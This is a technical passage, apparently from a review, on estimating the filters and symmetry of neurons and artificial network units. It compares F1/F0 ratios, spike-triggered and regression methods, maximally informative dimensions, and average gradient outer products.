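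Neuroscientists therefore move the stripes. They show the animal a drifting *grating*, a pattern of smooth light and dark bars, and record how the response changes as the bars pass. F0 is the mean response, and F1 is the amplitude of the part that rises and falls once per cycle. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, a modelling study, calls a cell simple if F1/F0 is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. It replaces the drifting grating with still gratings at different phases, which is also the convenient method for a network. With n evenly spaced phases θⱼ and activations yⱼ, measured relative to the activation for plain grey,

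F0 = (1/n) Σ yⱼ

F1 = (2/n) |Σ yⱼ exp(−iθⱼ)|

Moving a grating by half a cycle turns it into its negative. The response of a symmetric unit therefore repeats twice per cycle, and F1 is zero. For a unit with one filter, the grating's projection onto the filter is A cos θ, where A increases with contrast. If the unit is a ReLU, F1 = A/2 and F0 = A/π, so F1/F0 is π/2, or about 1.57. A response that is never negative can't have an F1/F0 above 2.

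Network units often break that last condition. A linear unit responds as strongly below its baseline as above it, so F0 is zero and the ratio is infinite. Forgetting to subtract the baseline causes the opposite error. The output z + 2 under a grating with A = 1 has F1 = 1 and F0 = 2, and the ratio of 0.5 would classify this purely linear response as complex. In *Response of the SFA units with respect to phase and orientation*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) trained 50 artificial units by *slow feature analysis*, which looks for outputs that change slowly as the input changes. They computed the ratio both from the full response and after setting negative values to zero. The ratio was below 1 for 45 of the units.

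The ratio also depends on contrast. For z² + z, F1 is A and F0 is A²/2, so the ratio is 2/A. The unit would count as simple at A = 1 and complex at A = 4. In *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, 114 of 365 complex cells in cats had a higher F1/F0 ratio at low contrast. A linear term that matters more for weak inputs would produce such a change, but so could other mechanisms. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives a formula for cells with a threshold, in which the F1/F0 ratio depends on the gap between the mean potential and the threshold divided by the modulation amplitude.

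Thresholds can also make units appear to fall into two separate types. In *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, the simulated neurons' ratios formed two clusters when computed from firing rates, but only one when computed from the voltage that drives the firing. The equivalent choice in a network is whether to read a neuron before or after its activation function. The weighted sum z is 100% odd, while ReLU(z) is 73% odd.

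Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*, compared the F1/F0 ratio with a more direct measurement. They flashed small bright and dark spots on a grey screen while recording from 300 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. For each neuron, they made one map of its responses to bright spots and another for dark spots. A correlation near 1 between the two maps indicates a complex cell, and a correlation near −1 indicates a simple cell. In the 98 neurons that they also tested with gratings, this correlation was only moderately related to F1/F0 (r = −0.61). *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* also used gratings and maps of bright and dark regions, and the two methods classified the cells in the same way.

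Mata and Ringach pointed out that the map correlation ignores the magnitude of the maps, so it can change completely when a weak response changes only slightly. Suppose a unit responds to a bright spot with 1 and to a dark one with −0.1. The maps have opposite signs, so their correlation is −1. If the response to the dark spot rises to 0.1, the correlation jumps to 1. They therefore multiplied the correlation by the magnitude of the smaller map divided by that of the larger one, which gives −0.1 and 0.1 in this example. With this measure, the neurons no longer fell into two groups.

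The correlation in the paired-input test doesn't jump like this, because both lists of activations have the same variance when the inputs are symmetric. If a unit has slope 1 for positive projections, its odd share is 80% when it outputs −0.1|z| for negative ones and 65% when it outputs 0.1|z|.

### The relative size of linear and quadratic terms

If a unit's response is quadratic, or a quadratic approximates it well, a researcher can compare the odd and even parts directly from the fitted coefficients. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, write such a unit as

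g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + bᵀx + constant

with the vector b here standing for their linear coefficients. The linear term is odd and the quadratic term is even. They point out that their relative size depends on the input, since doubling x doubles the linear term and quadruples the quadratic one.

They offer two ways to compare the linear and quadratic terms. The first compares them at the input that maximises the activation for a given length, usually the average length of the inputs. The second averages the logarithm of |linear term / quadratic term| over many inputs, so that a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1/3 cancel. A negative average means that the quadratic term is usually larger. They applied both methods to 50 units trained by slow feature analysis on patches of natural images. At the maximising input, the quadratic term exceeded the linear one in all but two units, one of which essentially computed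 the mean brightness of the patch. On average over 90,000 test inputs, the quadratic term was larger in all but four units.

Averaging the log ratio of the linear term to the quadratic term can give a different answer from comparing their variances. For z² + z under white noise, the linear term is larger in magnitude whenever |z| < 1, which happens for 68% of inputs. The average log ratio is about +0.64, so the linear term appears to dominate, although it accounts for only 33% of the variance. The log ratio describes a typical input, while the variance share gives more weight to the rare inputs that activate the unit strongly. Both measures are valid, but a researcher needs to say which one a claim refers to.

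Under white noise, the linear term has variance |b|², and the quadratic term has variance equal to half the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. The activation-weighted average estimates b, and the matrix M estimates H, so a researcher can approximate the odd share without paired inputs. For a ReLU unit, the approximate share is 76%, close to the exact 73%. But the sum must include only the eigenvalues that pass the significance test. With 784 pixels and 10,000 inputs, noise in the other eigenvalues would add about 10 to the quadratic term's estimated variance, whose true value is 0.08.

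### Which test for which kind of access?

A researcher who can choose the inputs should start with the paired-input test, because it requires the fewest assumptions, and then plot f(x) against f(−x). Gratings are more useful for comparing a network with published recordings from the visual cortex. Both methods require inputs with a meaningful negative. Sentences have no such negative, so researchers looking for two-sided neurons in a language model have to define it in a layer's activation space.

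If gradients are available, the same pairs provide a further check. A symmetric unit's gradient at −x is the negative of its gradient at x, so any nonzero components of their sum show which components of the input break the symmetry.

If only a record of inputs and activations exists, the researcher must rely on the average, the covariance and the response curve. A significant average under symmetric noise shows that the unit is asymmetric. If the average is not significant, the researcher should check the curve before calling the unit symmetric. With photographs, even a significant average does not establish asymmetry, because a set of photographs is not symmetric about grey. A symmetric unit can have a nonzero average if a pattern is more common than its negative.

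## What changes when the inputs are real data?

Almost every result so far relied on white noise. With photographs and text, the activation-weighted average and covariance can converge to wrong directions. But units deep in a network may hardly respond to white noise.

### The linearity condition

Take a unit with one filter, f(x) = g(z) with z = k·x, and inputs with mean zero and covariance C. All inputs with the same projection z get the same activation, so they enter the average as g(z) times their mean:

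E[x f(x)] = E[g(z) E[x | z]]

The average gives the right filter for every curve g if the expected input, given its projection, is linear in that projection. Statisticians call this the *linearity condition*. The only linear function consistent with the covariance is

E[x | z] = z Ck / (kᵀCk)

Substituting it gives a multiple of Ck, and multiplying that by C⁻¹ gives the direction of k. Chichilnisky's mirror-image argument for spherical inputs is a special case of this argument.

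Gaussian and other *elliptical* input distributions meet the condition for every filter. Samengo and Gollisch define an elliptical distribution as a spherical one that a linear transformation has stretched or compressed. Any other distribution may meet the condition for a particular filter by chance, but not for every filter.

### A failure with uncorrelated inputs

Suppose an image has two pixels that are independently +1 or −1, and a unit computes f = (k·x)³ with k = (1, 2). There are four equally likely inputs.

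| Input | Projection z | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −27 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 27 |

As z rises, the first pixel takes the values −1, 1, −1, 1, so it is not a linear function of z. Weighting each input by its activation and averaging gives (13, 14), which is about 16 degrees from (1, 2). The calculation includes every possible input, so the error isn't sampling noise. Whitening would not change the result, because the pixels are uncorrelated and have variance one, so C is already the identity matrix.

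However, on these four inputs, (x₁ + 2x₂)³ equals 13x₁ + 14x₂ exactly, because the square of each pixel is always 1. The average therefore gives a correct description of the unit on these inputs, and no method could single out (1, 2) without using other inputs.

The average can point in the wrong direction even when the inputs fill a region. If the pixels are independent and uniformly distributed with variance one, the average is (13.8, 20.4), which is 7.5 degrees from the correct direction. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long exponential tails, the average is (18, 54), which is 8.1 degrees off on the other side.

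The problem mostly disappears when the pixels are independent and the filter covers many of them, because a sum of many independent numbers is nearly Gaussian. For a filter with 24 weights of 1 and 24 weights of 2, the error with ±1 pixels is only 0.4 degrees. Pixels in a photograph are not independent, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

### How large is the error with photographs?

In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* (2004), Sharpee, Rust and Bialek tried to recover the filter of a simulated simple cell by averaging its inputs, which were 30 × 30 pixel patches from black-and-white photographs. The cell had one striped filter and tended to fire when a patch's projection onto that filter exceeded a threshold of 1.84 standard deviations. They weighted each patch by the exact probability of a spike, which removes neural noise and so matches the case of a network unit. After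 whitening, the average had a cosine of only 0.14 with the true filter, an angle of 82 degrees.

A control on another model cell compared photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix. Whitening recovered the filter from the noise but a distorted version of it from the photographs, so the error came from structure beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels. The error also depends on the shape of the response curve. When enough noise was added to the cell's threshold to make its response almost linear, whitening worked even with photographs. A network unit has no such noise to smooth its threshold.

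The whitening step causes part of the damage because it magnifies errors in directions where photographs vary little. Sharpee left out the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, using a held-out quarter of the data to choose the cutoff. For a similar model cell, this raised the cosine from 0.25 to 0.8. The estimate still had systematic errors, which affect a filter's preferred orientation less than the width of its stripes.

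Bruna and Hsu mention a more principled fix, which replaces each input x with its *score*, S(x) = −∇ log p(x), where p is the probability density of the inputs. Integration by parts then gives E[f(x) S(x)] = E[∇f(x)] for any smooth enough density. In the Laplace example, the score of a pixel is √2 times its sign, and averaging scores instead of pixels gives (15, 30), which is exactly the right direction. However, nobody has a formula for p when the inputs are photographs.

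### Three methods from regression

Statisticians developed their own ways to find a relevant subspace from inputs and outputs alone. Each has a close relative in neuroscience.

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, introduced a method that reverses the usual question. Instead of asking what activation to expect for an input, it asks what input to expect for an activation:

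1. Whiten the inputs.
2. Sort them by activation and cut the list into slices, for example ten of equal size.
3. Average the inputs in each slice.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of these averages, take its leading eigenvectors and transform them back to the original space.

With spikes, *sliced inverse regression* has only two slices, inputs that caused a spike and inputs that didn't. The averages of the two slices lie on one line, and the method reduces to the spike-triggered average. With more slices, the averages can point in different directions, so the method can find several filters. For a ReLU unit, all inputs with zero activation should go into one slice because they have no meaningful order.

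Slicing can find filters that both the average and the covariance miss. For the unit z³ − 3z, the average and the matrix M are both zero under white noise, but the activation exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so the average input in the top slice points along the filter. Sliced inverse regression still cannot find the filters of symmetric units such as |z| and z², because under white noise x and −x cancel within every slice.

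Cook and Weisberg (1991), in a comment on *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, proposed *sliced average variance estimation*. If V is the covariance matrix of the whitened inputs in a slice, the method averages (I − V)² over the slices and takes the leading eigenvectors. It is related to spike-triggered covariance and finds the filters of |z| and z². Squaring prevents slices with variance above 1 from cancelling slices with variance below 1, so the method also finds the filter of z⁴ − 6z² + 3, for which M is zero.

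Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each slice requires more data. If 10,000 noise images of 784 pixels are divided into ten slices, chance alone makes the variance within a slice range from about 0.01 to 3.6, depending on the direction.

The third method, *principal Hessian directions*, takes the eigenvectors of M, as in the covariance section. Bruna and Hsu credit it to a 1992 paper by Li and describe a case where it finds every relevant direction: a unit that outputs 1 inside a symmetric convex region and 0 outside. Cutting off the tails of the bell curve always reduces its variance, so each relevant direction has a negative eigenvalue. In *Dimension reduction for conditional mean in regression* (2002), Cook and Li list all three methods, along with ordinary least squares, as ways to estimate all or part of the relevant subspace.

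| Method | What it uses | Neuroscience relative | Condition on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced inverse regression | Means within slices | Spike-triggered average | Linearity |
| Sliced average variance estimation | Covariances within slices | Spike-triggered covariance | Linearity and constant covariance |
| Principal Hessian directions | Activation-weighted second moments | Spike-triggered covariance | Linearity and constant covariance |

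For units with several filters, *linearity* means that the expected input, given all the relevant projections, is a linear function of them. *Constant covariance* means that the covariance of inputs with the same relevant projections does not depend on the values of those projections. Gaussian inputs satisfy both conditions.

When the conditions fail, the second-moment methods can produce false filters. Take the unit z² with k = (1, 2) again, and two independent Laplace pixels of variance one. The matrix M has rows (5, 4) and (4, 20). Its eigenvalues are 21, along (1, 4), and 4, along (4, −1). The leading direction is 12.5 degrees away from k, and because both eigenvalues are positive, the unit seems to have two excitatory filters when it has only one. With uniform pixels, the false direction is suppressive instead.

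### What the current theory guarantees

Bruna and Hsu collect the known results on how the number of inputs a method needs grows with the dimension d. For Gaussian inputs, an exhaustive search over subspaces could find r filters to within an error ε from about dr/ε² inputs, but the computation would be impractical. When their coefficients aren't zero, the average and M need a number of inputs proportional to d, which is the best possible scaling.

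For a unit with information exponent s above 2, the best method that uses activations only as weights needs about d^(s/2) inputs. With 784 pixels and s = 3, this is about 22,000 inputs, multiplied by an unknown constant. But transforming the activations first can lower the exponent. For z³ − 3z, squaring every activation before computing M raises the coefficient along the filter from 0 to 36. Slicing has a similar effect because each range of activations can contribute separately.

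The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the output can give. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, but 4 for the unit from the previous section that outputs 1 when |z| is between 0.5 and about 1.61, and 0 otherwise. Transforming that unit's output only relabels its two values, and the inputs that produce each value have the same mean and variance along the filter as the noise as a whole. With an exponent of 4, the known efficient methods need on the order of d² inputs, about 615,000 for 784 pixels. Lower bounds for two broad classes of algorithms match this rate, which is evidence that no efficient method can do better.

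Network units have the advantage of being noise-free. Bruna and Hsu cite a result by Chen and Meka for noise-free polynomial units with a few filters, where the number of inputs needed to reach error ε grows only with log²(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about four times as many inputs instead of a hundred times as many. A deep unit that depends weakly on hundreds of other directions won't scale as well, because those directions act like noise.

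Bruna and Hsu call the assumption of Gaussian inputs a critical drawback. Some guarantees for gradient-based fitting still hold when the inputs are spherical or close to Gaussian, but photographs are neither. Methods based on gradient outer products do not assume Gaussian inputs, and a network's gradients can be computed exactly.

### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues proposed a method for spiking neurons that makes no assumption about the shape of the input distribution. For any candidate direction v, it makes two histograms of the projections v·x, one for all inputs and one for the inputs that caused spikes. It then looks for the direction along which the two differ most, as measured by

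I(v) = ∫ P(v·x | spike) log₂ [P(v·x | spike) / P(v·x)] d(v·x)

A single spike carries some amount of information, in bits, about the projection of the input onto a given direction. Projecting the input can't add information, so this amount is at most the information that the spike carries about the whole input. If the unit has one filter, projecting onto that filter reaches this maximum. This holds whether the inputs are noise, photographs or speech.

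A network unit whose activations are never negative can take part by weighting each input by its activation. The objective doesn't favour asymmetric units in principle, because a histogram with a hump on each side of zero also differs from the histogram of all inputs. These are exact values along the true filter under white noise:

| Unit | Information (bits) | Captured by mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
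| ReLU(z) | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| \|z\| | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| z² | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 1 if 0.5 < \|z\| < 1.61, otherwise 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

The ReLU unit carries exactly one more bit of information than |z|, and that bit is the sign of the projection. The last unit carries almost one bit along a filter that all three regression methods fail to find.

The final column corresponds to the information-theoretic method of Pillow and Simoncelli, called iSTAC, which replaces the weighted histogram with a bell curve of the same mean m and variance v. For whitened inputs, the information along one direction is then

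½ (v − 1 − ln v + m²) / ln 2

This puts the average and the covariance on the same scale, so there is no need to remove the average's direction before looking at the eigenvalues. It is also quicker than comparing full histograms, but *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* lists it among the methods that require Gaussian inputs.

### Searching for the best direction

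Maximising I(v) takes an iterative search because there is no formula for the answer. Sharpee and colleagues derive the gradient, which depends on the difference, within each bin of projections, between the mean of the inputs that caused spikes and the mean of all inputs. Any difference indicates something that the current direction misses. This method uses the actual mean of the inputs in each bin, whereas the simple average is valid only if that mean is linear in the projection.

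The search can get stuck at a local maximum, a direction that is better than its neighbours but not the best. To escape, the algorithm sometimes accepts a step that lowers the information, but does so less often as a "temperature" falls. For one direction, the researchers lowered the temperature by 5% after each step. For two directions, they had to lower it ten times more slowly, and they repeated this cooling four times or raised the temperature again whenever the search settled.

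With white noise, the search's starting point is a serious problem. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the filter. The information along it is roughly 1/784 of the total for an asymmetric unit and on the order of 1/784² for a symmetric one, so sampling noise easily hides the slope the search has to climb. The objective is equally valid for both kinds of unit, but the search is harder for symmetric ones. Starting from an eigenvector of M or from the result of a sliced method is a sensible way to avoid this.

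The search is easier with photographs because a few broad patterns account for most of their variation. Nearly every direction overlaps with those patterns, so even a random direction carries some information. Sharpee and colleagues found that one randomly chosen image was a good enough starting point.

### How well did it work?

With about 50,000 spikes from the simulated simple cell, the estimated filter had a cosine similarity of 0.920 ± 0.006 to the true one, compared with 0.14 for the whitened average. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek reported about 0.9 in an earlier, shorter account, *Maximally informative dimensions* (2003). The cell fired for roughly one patch in twenty, so 50,000 spikes correspond to about a million patches.

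This is a great improvement, but a cosine of 0.92 still means an angle of 23 degrees. The researchers' rule of thumb for the error, D/(2N) for D dimensions and N spikes, gives a cosine of 0.99, so it underestimates the error here. They also found that the filter kept improving after the information had almost stopped rising, so a flat objective does not show that the filter has converged.

They then simulated a complex cell that fired when its input's projection onto either of two filters was large enough, whether positive or negative. The best single direction captured about 60% of the information, but many random directions did nearly as well. With photographs, a high score for one direction is therefore weak evidence unless random directions score much lower. Two directions together captured about 90%, which matched the true pair within the error, and the cosine between the estimated and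 true planes was 0.82 ± 0.07.

The two directions have to be optimised together, because if a unit has two filters and the search allows only one, the best direction can lie partly outside the relevant subspace. Sharpee and colleagues show that this can happen when the expected input is not linear in the relevant projections. They treat uncorrelated inputs as safe, but the ±1 example shows that uncorrelated inputs can also fail this linearity condition.

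In a third simulation, a model auditory neuron received recordings of English and Russian prose as input. The spike-triggered averages from the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the maximally informative directions from both nearly matched the true filter. A researcher studying a network could similarly check estimated filters, without knowing the true ones, by comparing estimates from two different image collections.

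### Least squares or information?

Sharpee compared a family of objectives, the *Rényi divergences*, which raise the ratio of the two histograms to a power α. The information above is the limit as α approaches 1. Maximising the objective at α = 2 is equivalent to fitting a linear-nonlinear model with a free curve by least squares. With about 50,000 spikes, both objectives gave a cosine of 0.98 for a model simple cell. With many spikes, α = 1 has the smallest error in the family. In simulations with one to ten spikes per dimension, α = 1 still did slightly better than α = 2, a statistically significant difference, and both generally reached cosines of at least 0.7.

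This ranking matters little for network units, because Sharpee's derivation assumes that spikes are random. Least squares has practical advantages here. Its objective becomes the variance explained by the binned response curve, so it can handle negative activations and doesn't change when a constant is added to every activation. The information objective does change, because it treats activations as weights. Williamson and colleagues point out that errors in the histogram of all inputs also affect the information objective strongly where inputs are rare. They recommend estimating the curve directly and smoothing it.

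Some older fitting methods alternate between updating the filter and inverting the curve. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* notes that these methods work only for monotonic curves, so they can't fit |z| or z². Least squares with a free curve doesn't require inverting the curve.

### Quadratic models

Histograms become impractical when a unit has more than two or three filters. *Learning quadratic receptive fields* reviews a way around this, which is to reduce each input to a single number,

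q(x) = k·x + xᵀQx

and to estimate a curve from q to the activation. The eigenvectors of the matrix Q can describe many filters, yet the histogram stays one-dimensional. This is the *generalised quadratic model* that Almasi and colleagues fitted to neurons in the visual cortex of cats.

A researcher can fit k and Q either by maximising information, with the curve left free, or by maximum likelihood, with the curve chosen in advance. If the chosen curve is logistic, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, the maximum-likelihood problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optima. Both methods work for any input distribution if the model is right.

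With a free curve, the model covers all three example units, since |z| is the square root of z². It doesn't cover ReLU(k₁·x) + ReLU(k₂·x), whose contours have corners that no quadratic formula can produce. The size of Q is also a limit, because Q has as many distinct entries as M, although a 7 × 7 patch needs only 1,225. Quadratic models therefore suit units in early layers best.

### Noise or real data?

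Sharpee and colleagues expected their method to be most useful in higher areas of sensory cortex, where white noise drives neurons less effectively than natural stimuli do. Deep units in a network pose the same difficulty. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every noise image, the resulting average is also zero.

The choice of inputs also affects which filters the analysis finds. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(k₁·x) + ReLU(k₂·x − 3), where k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular filters of length one. Under white noise, the second term is active for about 0.1% of inputs, so the average is 0.5k₁ + 0.001k₂ and the unit seems to have one filter. In a collection of photographs where the pattern k₂ is common and strong, the same unit clearly depends on both filters. Both analyses are correct, because the best approximation with a few filters depends on which part of the input space the researcher samples.

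According to *Learning quadratic receptive fields*, the choice of inputs depends on the purpose of the study. Noise is enough to test a specific simple model, since a model that fails on any set of inputs is incomplete. Describing how a unit behaves on the inputs it normally receives requires test inputs closer to those.

There are compromises between the two:

- Gaussian noise with the covariance of photographs satisfies the linearity condition and contains the broad light and dark areas that white noise lacks. It has no edges or objects.
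- White noise centred on a photograph, the shifted noise described earlier, can activate a deep unit, but the result is valid only near that photograph.
- Adding the negative of every photograph makes the collection symmetric about grey, so a symmetric unit again has an average of zero. This does not make the expected input linear, and the negatives may look unnatural to the network.

If the inputs must be real data, the safest general choice is to fit the filter and a free curve together by least squares, starting from the whitened average or M. The simulated unit recommended earlier matters more here than with noise. Running the same photographs through a unit with a known filter measures the bias, and would have shown the bias of the whitened average in the simulations above.

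## What do gradients and weights add?

With a network's code, a researcher can compute the exact gradient of any unit's activation at any input. The software that trains networks already does this calculation, called *backpropagation*, and one gradient takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. A researcher studying a neuron in a brain has to estimate slopes by changing the stimulus and recording again.

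If a unit has one filter, f(x) = g(k·x), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = g′(k·x) k

Every gradient is a multiple of the filter k, so the gradient at a single input gives the filter exactly, up to a scale factor, provided the response curve isn't flat there. For a ReLU unit with 784 pixels, the gradient at any image that activates the unit has a cosine of 1 with the filter, while the activation-weighted average of 10,000 noise images had a cosine of 0.95.

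The size of the gradient is also useful because it gives the slope of the response curve. As z increases, the slope of ReLU(z) jumps from 0 to 1, the slope of |z| jumps from −1 to 1, and the slope of z² rises in a straight line. When the filter was inaccurate, activations alone could barely distinguish |z| from z², but a few gradients are enough to do so.

Deep units are harder, because their gradients point in different directions at different inputs.

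### The average gradient outer product

The mean gradient is a poor summary of these directions. It is zero for |z| and z², which is why the activation-weighted average fails for them. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) avoids the cancellation by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

For any direction u of length one, uᵀGu is the mean squared slope of f along u. Squares are never negative, so slopes at different inputs can't cancel. For a unit with one filter,

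G = E[g′(z)²] kkᵀ

and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is k. Under white noise of variance one, ReLU(z) has slope 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so its eigenvalue is ½. The slope of |z| is always 1 or −1, which gives 1. The slope of z² is 2z, which gives 4. The AGOP even finds the filter of z³ − 3z, with an eigenvalue of 18, although the average and the covariance both miss it.

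Only these numbers depend on the inputs being white noise. Each term of the average is a multiple of kkᵀ for any inputs. For the unit z² with k = (1, 2) and Laplace-distributed pixels, the AGOP is exactly 20kkᵀ, whereas the covariance gave a false second filter.

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for several filters. If f(x) = g(Lx), then G = Lᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] L, and the eigenvectors of G with nonzero eigenvalues normally span the whole relevant subspace. These eigenvectors are always perpendicular, as with the covariance, so they need not be the filters themselves. Statisticians used outer products of gradients long before this, but had to estimate the gradients from data. Engineers who study computationally demanding simulations call the span of the leading eigenvectors the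 *active subspace*.

The calculation is still possible when the input is large. The full matrix is as large as M, but 1,000 gradients for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels take up only 0.6 gigabytes, and the leading eigenvectors can be computed from the 1,000 × 1,000 table of dot products between the gradients.

### How many directions to keep

A deep unit's AGOP may have hundreds of nonzero eigenvalues, so the researcher has to decide how many eigenvectors to keep. When the inputs are white noise with variance one, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that the best model using only the projections onto the kept eigenvectors has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. For example, if a unit's activation has a variance of 2 and the discarded eigenvalues add up to 0.1, the kept directions explain at least 95% of the variance.

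The converse doesn't hold, so a large eigenvalue does not mean that a direction explains much. Consider a unit that computes

z₁ + 0.1 sin(20z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are projections onto perpendicular filters. The ripple along the second filter is small but steep. Its mean squared slope is 2, compared with 1 for the first filter, so the AGOP ranks the second filter first. Yet the ripple accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. The ranking reflects sensitivity to tiny changes, and a researcher interested in the unit's overall behaviour should check the variance explained as well.

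Photographs raise a similar problem, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. In the earlier two-pixel example, the variances along the two eigenvectors were 1.8 and 0.2. Suppose a unit's mean squared slope is 1 along the first and 2 along the second. The AGOP ranks the second direction higher, but multiplying each mean squared slope by the variance in that direction gives 1.8 and 0.4, which reverses the order. In general, the corrected matrix is C^½ G C^½, where G is the AGOP and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is the same as the AGOP computed with respect to whitened inputs.

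### The lost sign

A gradient and its negative have the same outer product, so a unit that computes z and one that computes |z| have the same AGOP, G = kkᵀ, even though the first response is odd and the second is even.

Comparing the AGOP with the mean gradient restores part of the missing information. The ratio

|E[∇f]|² / E[|∇f|²]

is 1 if the gradient is the same everywhere and 0 if the gradients cancel completely. It is ½ for ReLU(z) and 0 for |z| and z². With inputs distributed symmetrically about zero, a positive ratio proves that the response is asymmetric.

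A ratio near 0 proves much less. For a ReLU unit with a threshold, the ratio equals the fraction of inputs that activate it. ReLU(z − 2) has a ratio of 0.02, so it looks almost symmetric, although it never responds to a negative projection. The ratio is exactly 0 for z³ − 3z, even though that curve is odd.

Paired inputs solve this problem. If the researcher computes gradients at both x and −x, half their sum is the gradient of the unit's odd part, and half their difference is the gradient of its even part. Each part has its own AGOP, and under symmetric inputs the two matrices add up to G. The odd part's share of the total squared slope is then

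½ (1 + E[∇f(x)·∇f(−x)] / E[|∇f(x)|²])

The table gives exact values for white noise of variance one.

| Unit | AGOP along k | Ratio | Odd share of AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| ReLU(z) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| ReLU(z − 2) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 50% |
| \|z\| | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| z² | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| z³ − 3z | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The odd share for ReLU(z) was 73% in the paired-input test, which compares variances instead of slopes. Slopes give more weight to the high-degree terms of the Hermite expansion.

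The odd and even AGOPs also show where an asymmetry lies, which the paired-input test can't do. Both z² + z and z₁ + z₂² had an odd share of 33% in that test. For z² + z, the odd and even AGOPs have the same eigenvector. For z₁ + z₂², the odd AGOP contains only the first filter and the even AGOP only the second.

### The AGOP of a whole network

The best-known use of the AGOP concerns what networks learn, not single units. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes two matrices proportional in every layer:

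WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training data

W is the layer's weight matrix, f is the network's output, and the gradient is with respect to the layer's input. This is the *Deep Neural Feature Ansatz*. An ansatz is an educated guess that needs support from calculation or experiment. If it is right, a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output, and a researcher could recover WᵀW for the first layer without looking inside the network.

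They trained networks on photographs of celebrities' faces and compared the two matrices for the first layer. The correlation between the matrices' entries was 0.993 for detecting a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The leading eigenvectors looked identical. On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85 for networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. For these tasks, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices.

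They also used the AGOP to predict which image changes would make a network fail. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy was most sensitive to the pixels around the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered its accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing those pixels around the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to not far above chance. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes the images and measures the effect.

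Some of the agreement between the matrices follows from the chain rule, by which the AGOP for the first layer always has the form WᵀKW, where K is the AGOP with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The output can't depend on an input direction that W maps to zero. The ansatz adds the claim that K leaves the relative sizes of the directions roughly unchanged.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a two-layer network without activation functions, f(x) = AWx, is trained in tiny steps from weights close to zero, the layers stay balanced, so that WWᵀ = AᵀA. If the trained network stretches two input directions by factors of 4 and 1, then WᵀW has eigenvalues 4 and 1, while the AGOP has 16 and 1. For high-dimensional inputs, the correlation between the two matrices is typically about 0.98, even though their eigenvalue ratios differ by a factor of four. This example doesn't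 refute the ansatz, which is about nonlinear networks, but it shows that a correlation this high doesn't establish proportionality. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove exact versions of the ansatz for training one layer at a time, either in ensembles of networks or with the trained layer starting at zero.

The matrix WᵀW is the sum of wwᵀ over all the neurons in the layer, where w is a neuron's weight vector, so it describes the layer as a whole and not any one neuron's response function. To characterise a unit, the researcher has to differentiate that unit's activation rather than the network's output. The AGOPs of the activation and the output can be very different. For example, a unit may respond strongly to background texture that later layers filter out. The texture then dominates the unit's AGOP but is absent from the output's.

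### Gradients of a fitted model

A researcher who has only recorded inputs and activations has no function to differentiate, but can fit a differentiable model to the recordings and use its gradients. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in one setting, the model doesn't need to be very accurate for its gradients to be meaningful.

One analysis considers *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs and penalises complicated fits. The inputs have d entries, each independently +1 or −1, and the true function is a polynomial of a few projections of the input. Learning a polynomial of degree four accurately takes on the order of d⁴ examples. But if the polynomial's linear part involves every relevant direction, d^(1+δ) examples, for some δ between 0 and 1, are enough for the leading eigenvectors of the model's average gradient outer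 product (AGOP) to recover the relevant subspace as d grows. In simulations with d = 100, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the prediction error was still large.

The guarantee is weaker for a symmetric unit such as z². Because the unit has no linear part, the requirement rises to d^(2+δ), far more than the activation-weighted covariance needs. The theorem also covers only polynomials, so it excludes ReLU units.

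Another condition, *weak coherence*, means roughly that no single pixel carries too much of the relevant subspace. An example from the previous section shows why some such condition is necessary. On inputs of ±1, the unit (x₁ + 2x₂)³ equals 13x₁ + 14x₂, so a model fitted to those inputs may well have gradients along (13, 14). The unit's own gradient points along (1, 2) at all four inputs, because it depends on how the formula behaves between them. The data don't determine that behaviour, so a fitted model can predict well on similar data and still have the wrong gradients.

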